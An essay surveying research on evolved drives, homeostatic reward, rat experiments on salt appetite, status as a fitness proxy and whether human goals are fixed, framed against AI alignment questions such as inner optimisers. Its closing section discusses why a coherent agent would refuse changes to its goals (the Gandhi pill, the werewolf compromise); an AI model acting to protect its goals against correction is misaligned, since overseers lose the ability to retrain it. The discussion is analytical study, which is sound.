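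In his review *The evolution of happiness*, the economist Jason Collins says he dislikes the principal-agent metaphor. The metaphor risks reviving the idea that selection has foresight, but the models do not depend on it. They require only that individuals whose preferences lead to more reproductive success become more common, which can happen through small inherited changes, such as liking meat slightly more.

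Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, work out when such preferences help. In their model, a creature makes one decision, such as whether to eat some food. Its probability of surviving to reproduce is *p* if it eats and *q* if it doesn't. It receives an imperfect signal about each probability and uses the same rule to turn each signal into an estimate. Let Δ be the true difference, *p* − *q*, and δ the creature's estimate of it.

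The creature values success at 1 and failure at 0. It may also value the act of eating, by an amount *y*. It therefore eats whenever *y* + δ is greater than zero. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true difference on average, and show that the best value of *y* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}(\Delta \mid \delta = -y) = 0$$

The creature should be undecided exactly when eating makes no difference on average. If *y* is zero, the creature has no appetite and eats only because it believes eating will help it reproduce. Having no appetite is best only if eating and not eating really are equally good on average when the creature thinks they are.

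One of their examples shows how an appetite can help. Suppose that *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the creature always judges it correctly. Going without food always gives a 1/3 chance of success, but the creature's impression of this chance is random, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the creature thinks the choices are equal, eating gives a 1/2 chance of success on average, so eating is better by 1/6. The best appetite is *y* = 1/3. The creature succeeds 50% of the time without an appetite and about 52.5% of the time with this one, while a creature that knew both probabilities would succeed 55.6% of the time. The appetite closes a bit less than half of that gap.

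In this model, the strength of a drive corrects the creature's mistakes in close cases and does not measure how valuable the action is. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people need not enjoy courtship for its own sake if they enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it. By contrast, the urge to blink becomes too strong to resist after a few seconds, because a person rarely has good information that it would be wise to stop blinking for a minute.

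This argument depends on the creature using one rule for all its signals. If it could process each kind of information correctly, the best value of *y* would be zero. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but they argue that any real brain must use rules that are coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. Random mutation can easily make people like carrots a little more, whatever the reason carrots are good for them, but it can far less easily produce a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A. Mutation can also intensify sexual desire much more easily than it can build in the knowledge that a random sexual encounter has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth.

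The creature in Samuelson and Swinkels's model still values reproductive success, and they show only that selection should add an appetite to this desire. The model therefore explains why people enjoy eating, but not why most of them lack any strong wish for descendants. Explaining that requires the earlier arguments about how difficult such a wish would be to encode and to act on.

The model also suggests that one set of preferences may not be enough. Suppose our ancestors could judge fairly well whether a hunting trip was dangerous, but were bad at judging whether a famine might come next year. They would then have done better if they trusted their own judgement about hunting but found it hard to leave meat already in front of them. A stronger love of meat in general would also push people into dangerous hunts. Selection could avoid this by making uneaten meat unpleasant to look at. Samuelson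 and Swinkels use this to explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. If they are right, what a person wants can depend on what is in view, and selection can favour this even though it makes the person's choices look inconsistent.

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, apply similar reasoning to happiness, which they model as a tool for ranking possible actions. They find that the best such tool measures success against a benchmark that changes with the individual's prospects. For example, a fisherman who moves to a better lake may be delighted to catch six fish a day, until six becomes normal and only eight delights him. They derive habituation and comparison with peers from this updating. Happiness then fluctuates a lot but keeps returning to its long-run average. Someone with ten children would therefore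 not necessarily be happier in the long run than someone with two, even if happiness had been an excellent guide to having children.

### Simulated drives

Computer simulations offer some evidence for these arguments, at least in small artificial worlds. An animal needs some standard of success before it can learn. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that an animal must have an inborn system for evaluating how its actions affect its fitness, and that this system has to evolve together with the behaviour it evaluates. They describe simulated populations in which such a system evolves.

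Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur when natural selection was the only feedback. They put populations of simulated organisms in an artificial world, some able to learn and some not. The evaluations that guided learning also evolved. Populations that combined evolution with learning were better at adapting and surviving to the end of the simulation than those with only one of the two. This result supports the idea that selection can supply the standard an organism learns by, but the study did not directly compare drives with a desire for fitness.

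Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made that comparison. They define the best reward function as the one that leads a learning agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big(F(h)\big)$$

Here *r* is a reward function, *h* is the history of an agent that learns from those rewards in a randomly chosen environment, and *F* is the fitness of that history. Like the formulas of Hubinger and colleagues, this one has two levels. The agent learns from reward during its life, and the outer process selects reward functions only by the resulting fitness.

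In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 time steps in a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. In each environment, one corner always had food and another always had water, but these corners differed between environments. The agent's fitness was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Eating satisfied hunger for only one step. Drinking did not directly increase fitness, but the agent could not eat when thirsty. After it drank, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step.

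The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation and adjusts those estimates with experience. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Some rewarded only what counted towards fitness, so they distinguished hungry from not hungry but ignored thirst.

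Many other reward functions produced higher fitness than the best of these. When the agent was hungry, the best function overall gave it a reward of −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. This extra penalty of only 0.04 for thirst made a large difference. Every function that did better than the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, although drinking did not itself add to fitness. Heavier penalties made agents drink more often and eat less, so only a fairly narrow range of penalties improved fitness.

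The penalty helped because the agent had limited time to learn. Q-learning converges on the best behaviour for whatever reward it receives, so an agent rewarded only for eating would eventually discover that it had to drink. The penalty for thirst gave it useful feedback much earlier. Robson makes a similar point about having too few offspring to learn from, rather than too little time.

The researchers tested every reward function on a list instead of evolving them, and they allowed rewards to depend only on hunger and thirst. Q-learning agents also do not plan ahead using a model of the world. An agent that knew from the start that thirst prevents eating could have planned a trip to the water without finding thirst unpleasant. The experiment therefore shows that drives can beat a reward for fitness alone when an agent has to learn by trial and error, but it is weaker evidence about agents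 that understand their surroundings.

### When wanting descendants would work better

Samuelson and Swinkels give an exact condition under which selection would favour a wish for descendants alone. If a creature fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world, wanting only to maximise its expected number of descendants is strictly better than also wanting to eat or have sex. It may still make mistakes when its information is incomplete, but an added appetite would make its choices worse.

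No human has ever been in that position, though people today are closer to it than their ancestors were. They know about genes, and parents can use the results of a clinical trial that followed 20,000 children without taking part in it. The environment has also changed faster than drives can adapt, as the sperm bank example shows. A man who wanted descendants above all else and used what is now common knowledge would probably leave far more of them than a man with ordinary desires.

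As dynomight notes, selection would now very strongly favour any genes that led people to donate sperm on a large scale. Suppose that one person in a million carried such a variant and that carriers had ten times as many children as everyone else. If that advantage held, half the population would carry the variant after about six generations, or 150 years. But the demand for donated sperm would run out long before then, and there may be no such variant.

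Even if a gene that led men to donate to sperm banks did spread, it would not have to produce a wish for descendants. A gene for a strong liking for visits to the sperm bank would spread just as well for as long as sperm banks existed, and selection would then have built another drive. A wish for descendants would have the advantage only if ways of having children kept changing too quickly for new drives to evolve, and people understood each new way well enough to use it.

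## How drives work and how goals are learned from them

Selection built some drives into the human brain, which has to learn nearly everything else. A newborn likes sweet tastes and cries when it is cold, but it doesn't know what a bakery or a coat is. Whether a person can be said to have one lasting objective depends partly on how these innate reactions connect with what the person later learns to want.

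### Innate circuits and flexible goals

Many innate reactions depend on the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of separate circuits, each with its own hard-wired behaviour directed at a single bodily or reproductive goal, such as feeding, drinking or mating.

More flexible goals come from circuits that link the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, with the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions. What these circuits learn differs from person to person. Learned goals often conflict, and Kurth-Nelson and colleagues compare the striatum to a parliament that arbitrates between them. People also invent new goals when something blocks their old ones. On their account, each goal is a proxy for fitness, and the mixture tracks fitness better when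 the goals are balanced than when one takes over, as happens in addiction.

The article is a short commentary on other people's research, and "parliament" is a metaphor rather than a mechanism. The fixed-objective reading requires that the flexible goals keep serving the basic drives after they are learned. The article's statement that they are learned "in service of basic drives" doesn't establish this.

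### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define exactly what a drive contributes by defining reward in terms of the body's needs. Their definition connects two kinds of theory. Theories of reinforcement learning usually take the reward as given and explain how an animal gets more of it. Theories of bodily regulation explain why a thirsty animal needs water, but not how it learns where to find some.

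They describe the state of the body at time *t* by a list of quantities, such as glucose level and temperature. Call the whole list *H*ₜ and its separate entries *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. Each quantity has a set point, *h*\*, which is its ideal level. The drive is the distance of the body from its set points:

$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_{i} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

The constants *m* and *n* control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. If an animal eats or drinks something that changes its body by *K*ₜ, the reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

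$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

In the simplest case there is one quantity, say salt, and *m* and *n* are both 1. Suppose the set point is 10 and a salty drink adds 3. An animal at level 10 is at the set point, so the drink moves it 3 away and the reward is −3. For an animal at level 5, the drink reduces the distance from 5 to 2, so the reward is +3. The drink and the formula are the same in both cases, but the animal should avoid the drink in the first and seek it in the second. Someone who recorded only what the animal went after would report that its goal had reversed.

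With these constants, the drink is worth 3 at both level 5 and level 7, but real animals work harder for food the hungrier they are. Keramati and Gutkin therefore make *n* larger than *m*, and both larger than 1. If *n* is 4 and *m* is 2, the drive from a single quantity is the square of the distance. The drink is then worth 5² − 2² = 21 at level 5, 9 at level 7, and −9 at level 10.

With the same constants, one need can reduce the reward from meeting another. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and eats exactly that much. If it lacks nothing else, the reward is 9. If it is also 5 units short of water, the drive falls only from about 26.6 to 25, so the reward is less than 2. This fits evidence that, for example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

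Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this reward will keep its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it gives less weight to rewards further in the future. Let γ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the animal multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. Writing *D*ₜ for the drive at step *t*, the total discounted reward rearranges to

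$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

The animal cannot change *D*₀, its starting point, so it can raise the total only by lowering the later deviations. Without discounting, the intermediate steps cancel out and only the first and last states matter. An animal could then go hungry for a week without lowering the total, as long as it ate at the end.

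A fixed standard of this kind can still support a lot of learning. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after a distinctive cue. On the first day their temperature dropped sharply, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance when the cue appeared, although the right temperature had not changed.

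### Taste as a proxy

Digestion is slow, but food is rewarding as soon as it reaches the mouth. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body, and works out the reward from this estimate. They cite an older experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to the mouth. The animals showed no interest in a key that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach, even though both routes satisfied their thirst equally well. The estimate can be wrong. Saccharin tastes as if it contained calories, and animals seek it out although it contains none.

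Salt is an even clearer case. Sodium-deficient rats that have never encountered lithium drink lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, and prefer both to potassium chloride. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, attribute this to nerve fibres in the tongue that respond to sodium and lithium but not to potassium. Lithium does not relieve a sodium shortage, so the drive itself relies on a proxy, a taste that went with sodium where rats evolved. The proxy fails when an experimenter offers a salt that the rats' ancestors rarely met.

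Duriez and colleagues also applied the homeostatic formula to dopamine, a chemical messenger that many researchers think signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. In rats, the dopamine response to the taste of salt grows with sodium deprivation and shrinks as the animal gets enough. The simulated rats showed the same pattern. Because the model had first been tuned to rats' drinking behaviour, its success with dopamine is stronger evidence for it than its success with drinking.

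*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports the same dependence on need. However, blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, changed the animals' water intake but not their salt appetite. The formula may therefore be a good guide to how rewarding salt is without showing which part of the brain makes the animal want it.

### The salt lever

If a drive works this way, a change in the body should be able to make something disgusting attractive. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether such a change could also make a signal for the disgusting thing attractive, before the animal could learn that its tastes had changed.

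Researchers fitted rats with a tube that delivered liquid directly into the mouth. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound, and then the rat got a squirt of solution about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

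After at least 50 such pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the effects of severe sodium deficiency. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state before. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing.

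The rats tasted the salt again only afterwards, and most of their reactions were now the tongue and paw movements rats make when they like a taste. Several days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, they again found the lever partly repulsive, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

These results are hard to explain if the appeal of a cue is just a stored summary of past rewards. Every past experience had taught the rats to avoid the lever, so on that view they should have kept avoiding it until they had tasted the salt a few times and found it pleasant. The homeostatic formula does not explain the results by itself either, because an animal that learned a separate value for the lever in each bodily state would have had no value stored for a state it had never been in. The rats must have predicted the salt when they saw the lever, and their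 brains must have evaluated this prediction according to what their bodies needed then. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that does this.

The brain data support the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons, in separate groups of rats. The lever and the sodium deficiency together raised Fos in part of the nucleus accumbens by about 1,700% over normal rats. The deficiency alone had a smaller effect in fewer areas. The researchers acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find any lever attractive, but that would not explain why the lever that predicted nothing stayed unattractive.

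### A drink whose value rats had to learn

Earlier experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seem to contradict this result. Steven Byrnes compares the two in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. In the version he describes, hungry rats could press a lever to get sugar water and pull a chain to get food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and the chain. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, even though only the lever had given them a drink.

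Before training, other rats received free sugar water and pellets from time to time. Those that received them while thirsty later pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain, but those that received them while hungry did not. The rats apparently had to drink sugar water while thirsty to learn that it was worth having in that state.

In Balleine's first study of this kind, a rat that had pressed the lever then had to walk to a food compartment and push open a flap. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but they did not open the flap. Rats that had trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. Pressing the lever depended on what the rats had previously learned about the food, while opening the flap depended on whether they were hungry now.

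### Byrnes's steering system and learning system

Byrnes explains both sets of results with a general theory of how drives produce goals. He divides the brain into a steering system and a learning system. The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome specifies its circuits. The learning system includes the cortex and the striatum, and it learns about the world over a lifetime.

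A girl tries chocolate cake for the first time at her aunt's house. Her learning system already has concepts such as "plate" and "my aunt's kitchen", and it now forms one for this soft, brown food. Her steering system has no concept of cake, but its innate circuits respond to sugar and fat by sending a strong positive signal to the learning system. The learning system uses the signal to improve its predictions, so thoughts about eating cake now come with an expectation that things will go well. A week later, her mother asks what she wants to do on Sunday. The girl thinks of visiting her aunt and eating cake there, and the expectation makes the idea attractive. She argues for the visit and points out that they could take the early bus.

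In *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"*, Byrnes says such a taste installs a new goal, which the person may then use all her intelligence to pursue. The steering system needs only a few ways of recognising good and bad events, and the learning system learns what leads to those events.

In a later post, Byrnes adds that the steering system gets its information about the future only from the learning system's forecasts. One of these is a general forecast of how well things are going, which he calls valence. Many others predict specific bodily events, such as salt arriving in the mouth, and can trigger reactions like salivation. He proposes that the specific forecasts fade quickly when a delay or distraction comes before the event, whereas valence can reach back through many steps.

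This would explain why the rats behaved so differently in the two experiments. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. The rats' learning system therefore produced a specific forecast of salt, and their steering system, which has an innate rule that salt is good during a deficiency, responded positively. The rats that worked for sugar water had to press a lever, walk to a compartment and open its flap. Their specific forecast of sugar water was too weak when they pressed the lever, so their behaviour depended on the general forecast, which they had learned while hungry. When a rat reached the flap, the sugar water was close enough for the specific forecast to affect its behaviour.

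The flap may also have smelled of food, which would be a simpler explanation. But Byrnes cites a 1995 follow-up that examined the effect of distance between action and outcome more systematically. Experience in the new bodily state made only a slight difference to actions with almost immediate results, and a larger difference to actions further from the outcome.

Byrnes presents his theory as a hypothesis and makes no serious attempt to rule out its rivals. He devised it after both results were known, and he points out that it is hard to work backwards from behaviour to the processes that produced it. But the theory does make sense of a familiar experience. He reports that when his children miss a meal, they become grumpy rather than hungry, and are astonished by how much they want their food once they take a bite.

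### Wanting the cake or wanting the reward

The girl's plans for Sunday are about cake rather than the signal from her steering system. Byrnes thinks that someone who wanted the signal itself, and cake only as a means of getting it, would be a kind of hedonist, and that most people are not. For example, someone may refuse to try a drug because she is afraid of becoming addicted. If she wanted reward as such, the drug's power to produce it would be a reason to take it. But she recognises that the drug would give her a goal she does not want to have, and she plans to prevent this. Byrnes sees most productivity tricks similarly, as ways for people to manage the signals their brains will send them later.

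Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two writers on alignment, hold more generally that reward shapes a person's values without becoming what the person values. Reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and the girl was thinking about cake at the time. Like the woman who wanted soup, she need never have thought about the reward itself.

Balleine's rats fit this view well. Those that pressed the lever when they were no longer hungry were acting on the value that past reward had given it. But the salt experiment shows that the view is incomplete, at least for rats. If drives affected wants only by strengthening what had come before a reward, the rats should have stayed at the far side of the cage, because nothing good had ever followed the salt lever. In Byrnes's theory, the steering system also reacts to forecasts as they occur, so a drive can change what an animal wants before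 the animal has any new experience to learn from.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie gives reward a larger role. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) argues that selection is too slow to guide anyone's choices directly, so goals within a lifetime must depend on patterns of reward. Motives compete for control of behaviour, and those that bring more reward win. An addiction wins in the same way, and he thinks it differs from an ordinary goal only in its timing, because the addict prefers the drug when it is close at hand and regrets it at other times.

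Ainslie adds, however, that a proxy can become "a goal in its own right" if it makes a good enough story. His examples include believing that it is morally good to avoid a certain food, or that Matisse painted the picture one has bought. Such beliefs can be rewarding in imagination, whether or not they predict anything in the world. The woman who gave up her grandmother's chicken soup when she became a vegetarian might be an example. Ainslie would say that her new principle survives because it keeps rewarding her, while on Pope and Turner's view it could simply be what she now cares about. The two explanations differ on whether her principle would last if it stopped being rewarding, and none of the experiments on rats can settle that.

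### Did evolution align people with social status?

These accounts work best for things like salt and sugar, which the tongue can detect. Social status is harder to explain this way, though people make plans lasting decades to obtain it. People have no sense organ for status, and its markers range from cattle to academic citations. It also does not fit the homeostatic formula very well, because there is no obvious level of admiration beyond which more becomes unpleasant.

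Eli Tyre, in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, took this as a reason to doubt the usual story that evolution failed at alignment. He argued that selection may not have made people pursue fitness, but it did "shockingly well" at making many of them pursue status. People recognise status and compete for it in careers that did not exist a century ago, so the drive seems to have survived the move to modern civilisation far better than the link between sex and reproduction did.

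The obvious reply is that if reproduction is the base objective of selection, then status is a proxy for it, like sweetness. A programmer needs to be able to choose which goal an AI system pursues, and a process that always leads to some recognisable goal, but not necessarily the one she wants, does not let her do that.

It is also unclear whether "status" names a target that people hit or just describes wherever they ended up. Tyre raised this worry in a footnote, and a later review of his post develops it with the example of grooming, which is a marker of status in some primates. Learning this gave the reviewer no new desire to be groomed. People seek the kinds of status that humans happen to care about, and if human genes had been slightly different, "human status" would have meant something slightly different too. The concept can also explain too much, since it accounts for a man spending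 Friday evening with his friends, to strengthen his position among them, as easily as it accounts for him staying at work to get a promotion. It does rule some things out, since few people go out of their way to look incompetent.

Another commenter on Tyre's post distinguishes several claims that the post treats as one. People clearly use their understanding of the world to gain status and plan for it over long periods, but they do the same for love and for raising children. To show that status is a special success, Tyre would also need to show that a person's various status-related motives add up to a single purpose, or that they match a target that someone could define without first looking at what people pursue. Nobody seems to have defined status precisely enough to check, which makes this objection difficult to answer.

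In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that the status drive may have gone badly wrong. He proposes that people judge their overall rank in society partly by their absolute wealth. Before the industrial revolution, average wealth differed little between societies or over a lifetime, so anyone who was wealthy in absolute terms was probably also wealthy compared with other people. Today nearly everyone in a rich country is as wealthy as a past elite, so on Hanson's hypothesis they feel and behave like people of high rank. They stay in education longer, have more opinions about politics and work harder for further marks of distinction. If he is right, people still want status but are bad at detecting how much they have. His evidence is that the hypothesis fits a long list of modern trends, but many of these have other plausible explanations. A direct test would have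 to check whether people judge their rank partly by absolute wealth.

Tyre later called his post badly written and put forward a narrower claim. He accepts that evolution did not align people with inclusive fitness, and he no longer draws any conclusion about how easy alignment is. He disputes one explanation of that failure, that selection can only make people want things close to what they see, hear and taste. Male sexual desire seems to fit this explanation, since a man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually still finds her attractive. The desire for status does not seem to fit, because no list of sights and sounds would cover everything people count as prestige. People will even work hard for a reputation on an internet forum where nobody sees their face.

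The argument is much stronger in this form, and it bears on why people lack a strong wish for descendants. One difficulty was that the genome would have to attach a desire to the concept "grandchild" before a child had learned it. The desire for status suggests that selection has overcome this difficulty at least once.

In a reply to Tyre, Byrnes sketches how that could happen without a gene for the concept of status. He proposes an innate reward that occurs mainly when another person, especially a friend or someone we admire, feels good about us while interacting with us. At first, this reward depends on meeting people face to face. The learning system uses the same concept of happiness for other people as for oneself, which helps an innate reaction apply to their feelings. The reward then extends to similar situations, such as praise from a stranger online. Byrnes thinks this mechanism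 works for some social goals but would not work for an arbitrary concept like inclusive fitness.

On this view, people have a drive for approval, and the goals they learn from it include a film career and a seat at the right table in the school canteen. Status is what an observer sees when looking at such goals together. People could satisfy the drive without gaining status, and Byrnes mentions the possibility that they will become addicted to digital friends whose flattery provides the feeling of approval. His sketch is plausible, but nobody has yet traced the brain mechanisms it proposes in the way that researchers have traced the appetite for salt.

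A drive of this kind could have evolved only if it helped people to reproduce. von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, combined 288 results from 46 studies to test whether higher-status men had more reproductive success. They measured status by physical strength and size, hunting ability, wealth and political influence. Their measures of reproductive success included the number of wives or affairs, children born and surviving children. They left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception and modern medicine.

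The overall correlation was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31). Higher status was associated with more mates and more births, and more weakly with child survival. The effect on the number of surviving children was about a third smaller in monogamous societies. The prediction was that the effect might be weaker among foragers, who tend to be more egalitarian, but the correlation was 0.18 for both foragers and agricultural societies.

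Von Rueden and Jaeggi report a figure of 0.80 for the link between rank and mating success in other male primates. This figure is on a transformed scale and corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66, while the human figure is almost the same on both scales. The primate figure also covers only mating success, whereas the human figure combines a mixture of measures. The gap is still large, and status appears to matter much less for reproduction in men than in other male primates.

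The association was about equally strong for all four measures of status. This gives some support to Tyre's narrower claim, because a man with an inborn desire for one particular marker, such as a large herd, would have done badly in a society that admired hunters. A drive to seek whatever earned respect locally would have worked whether people admired herds or hunting. But the studies recorded men's status and how many children they fathered, not what the men wanted, and they included no data on women's status. A correlation of 0.19 also means that status accounts for less than 4% of the variation in reproductive success, so status was a weak proxy for fitness even before contraception.

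## General planning and whether any human goal is fixed

A man who wants respect may build up a herd of cattle or publish papers, depending on what his neighbours admire. Either way, he uses the same abilities, such as saving money, keeping appointments and working out whom to persuade. Because these abilities can serve many different goals, an observer cannot tell from his planning alone whether all his plans serve one lasting objective.

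### A planner that takes any goal

A general planner is a procedure that takes a goal and a model of the world and returns a plan. Let *g* be the goal, which gives every outcome a score, and let *M* be the model. An ideal planner returns

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_M\big(g(\text{outcome of } p)\big)$$

This is the plan *p* whose outcome scores highest on average, according to the model. Real planners settle for a good plan and fail at many problems. In Hubinger and colleagues' formula for an inner optimiser, the objective is part of the system. Here the objective *g* is an input, so one can replace it without changing the planner.

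A\*, a standard route-finding method, shows how this can work. It chooses which town to explore next by adding the distance already covered to the straight-line distance from that town to the destination. If the destination changes from Seattle to Denver, the straight-line distance changes for nearly every town, but the map and the method stay the same.

The straight-line distance is the answer to an easier problem, in which roads can go anywhere. People seem to use similar shortcuts. A woman who needs groceries probably considers only time at first and finds a free hour, then picks the shop nearest to where she will be, and only then considers that the ice cream might melt. This saves her from imagining and comparing hundreds of complete trips. If she is always busy, finding a free hour first will also help her plan a dental appointment or a trip to the cinema, so the shortcut depends much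 more on her circumstances than on her goal.

The benefit of splitting problems into parts is also a reason to expect planners to be general. Suppose a plan has six steps, with ten options at each, which makes a million possible plans. If every sensible plan passes through one of ten halfway points, the planner can search 1,000 ways to reach each point and 1,000 ways to continue from it, or 20,000 partial plans in all. To do this, it must accept reaching a halfway point as a goal, which a planner built for a single goal could not do. One reusable procedure also takes fewer instructions to specify than a separate procedure for every goal, which is part of the case for expecting planning inside trained neural networks.

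### Four claims about human goals

Arguments about human planning often run together four claims:

- People can plan for a very wide range of goals.
- People have innate drives.
- Everything a person plans serves one top-level goal that never changes.
- People can revise their goals by thinking about them.

Few people in this debate deny that drives are innate, and most accept that planning is general, but neither claim implies that humans have a fixed top-level goal. A car's navigation system can plan a route to any destination without having a permanent one. A fixed goal does not require general planning either, since a chess program has the fixed goal of winning but can plan only chess moves.

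A person can revise his goals by reflection and still have a fixed top-level goal, provided that reflection changes only the means. For example, a student who wants to be a lawyer may give up the idea when he realises he would hate the work. If he wanted to be a lawyer only so that people would admire him, his top-level goal may be unchanged. The view that this goal is fixed is wrong only if reflection, or something else in his life, can change the standard by which he judges careers.

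### The case for a fixed objective

The fixed-objective reading is much harder to refute if it includes drives for approval, curiosity and the care of children as well as food, warmth and sex. It then holds that a person's planning always serves the total satisfaction she expects from all these drives over her life, whether or not she knows it. On this view, when she takes up the cello, she has found a new way to satisfy drives she already had.

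Some of the evidence on drives fits this well, since the homeostatic formula and the salt-lever experiment both suggest that an animal's wants can change while its underlying standard stays the same. Bodily needs also shape very long plans. People work for decades partly to have food and a warm house, and argument is unlikely to stop them wanting either.

Defenders of a fixed objective also argue that something has to determine which goal a person pursues at any moment. A woman with one free evening could study, see a friend or sleep. If all three are means to the same end, she can compare them by how well each serves it. Without such an end, it may seem hard to explain how she could choose at all.

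However, a way of settling conflicts need not be a goal. In a market, bids determine how much barley goes to brewers and how much to cattle farmers, although the market has no goal for barley. Goals in the brain could compete similarly, as in Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' comparison of the striatum to a parliament. Some goals could then grow stronger over the years while others fade.

### The case for changing goals

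The blogger nostalgebraist asks why natural selection or gradient descent would produce a mind with a fixed terminal goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Writers on AI risk often imagine a mind with a single such goal. An outermost process decides which abilities to use to achieve the goal, and nothing that happens inside the mind can change it. nostalgebraist calls this structure a "wrapper". Humans became far more capable than other apes, apparently without acquiring this structure. Their abilities look more like tools that can serve many different goals.

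nostalgebraist offers a range of examples, because any single one might have a special explanation. Some people who grew up eating meat come to care about animals, and most of them did not secretly care all along. A believer whose whole aim was to serve God loses her faith and needs something else to do. A mathematician devotes his life to a subject he had once never heard of. Some people have children partly because they expect parenthood to change what they value, and they welcome the change. People also seek power less than one would expect of a mind with a single goal, since power helps with almost any goal. When they do seek it, they often want it for its own sake.

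Someone who thinks humans have a fixed objective can reinterpret each of these examples. Perhaps mathematics turned out to satisfy the mathematician's curiosity better than anything else, and perhaps the believer only changed her mind about what exists. The examples don't rule out a deeper standard, but they show that the goals people can state often change, so anyone who believes in such a standard needs evidence for it.

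nostalgebraist also argues that goals have to be revisable because they are about things in the world, and people's understanding of the world changes. A boy of eight loves spaceships. At eighteen he loves astronautical engineering, and at thirty he loves a branch of theoretical physics. To hold him to his original goal, someone would have to decide what a spaceship is in the mind of an eight-year-old, and then make a grown physicist serve that idea. Parents face a stranger version of the problem. A mother may say she will love her child whatever happens, but if a machine could replace the child's mind with Napoleon's, she would have to decide whether her love extends that far, and nothing she felt before settles the answer. This is a serious difficulty for a fixed goal about the world, though less so for a fixed set of drives, since a drive can depend on signals such as sweetness or pain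 that do not change their meaning as a person learns.

Reflection can also add new goals while keeping the old ones. Suppose a woman who has always tried to be honest and kind has to choose between two charities. She can't settle the choice by appealing to honesty or kindness, so she adopts the principle of doing the most good overall. She soon notices that following it would sometimes mean breaking promises, so she applies it only to her donations. Her older values limited what the new one could become, but she had no single higher goal guiding the change.

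### Would a coherent agent protect its goals?

The best-known answer to nostalgebraist uses a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he judges the pill by his current values, which oppose killing. Any agent that judges a change of goals by its current goals will tend to refuse for the same reason. nostalgebraist accepts this, but replies that it explains only why an agent with a fixed goal would keep it, not how the agent came to have one.

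Others respond that goals may start out unstable and become stable because changing them wastes resources. One of them compares an agent with changing goals to Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice will look for a cure or a way to restrain the werewolf. The two might also agree on a compromise and become a single agent that pursues it. Suppose each pays £50 to rearrange the house whenever she takes over. With twelve full moons a year, they spend £1,200 between them, which they could spend on things they both like if they agreed on where to put the furniture. Both would benefit from a stable goal, though each would prefer it to be her own.

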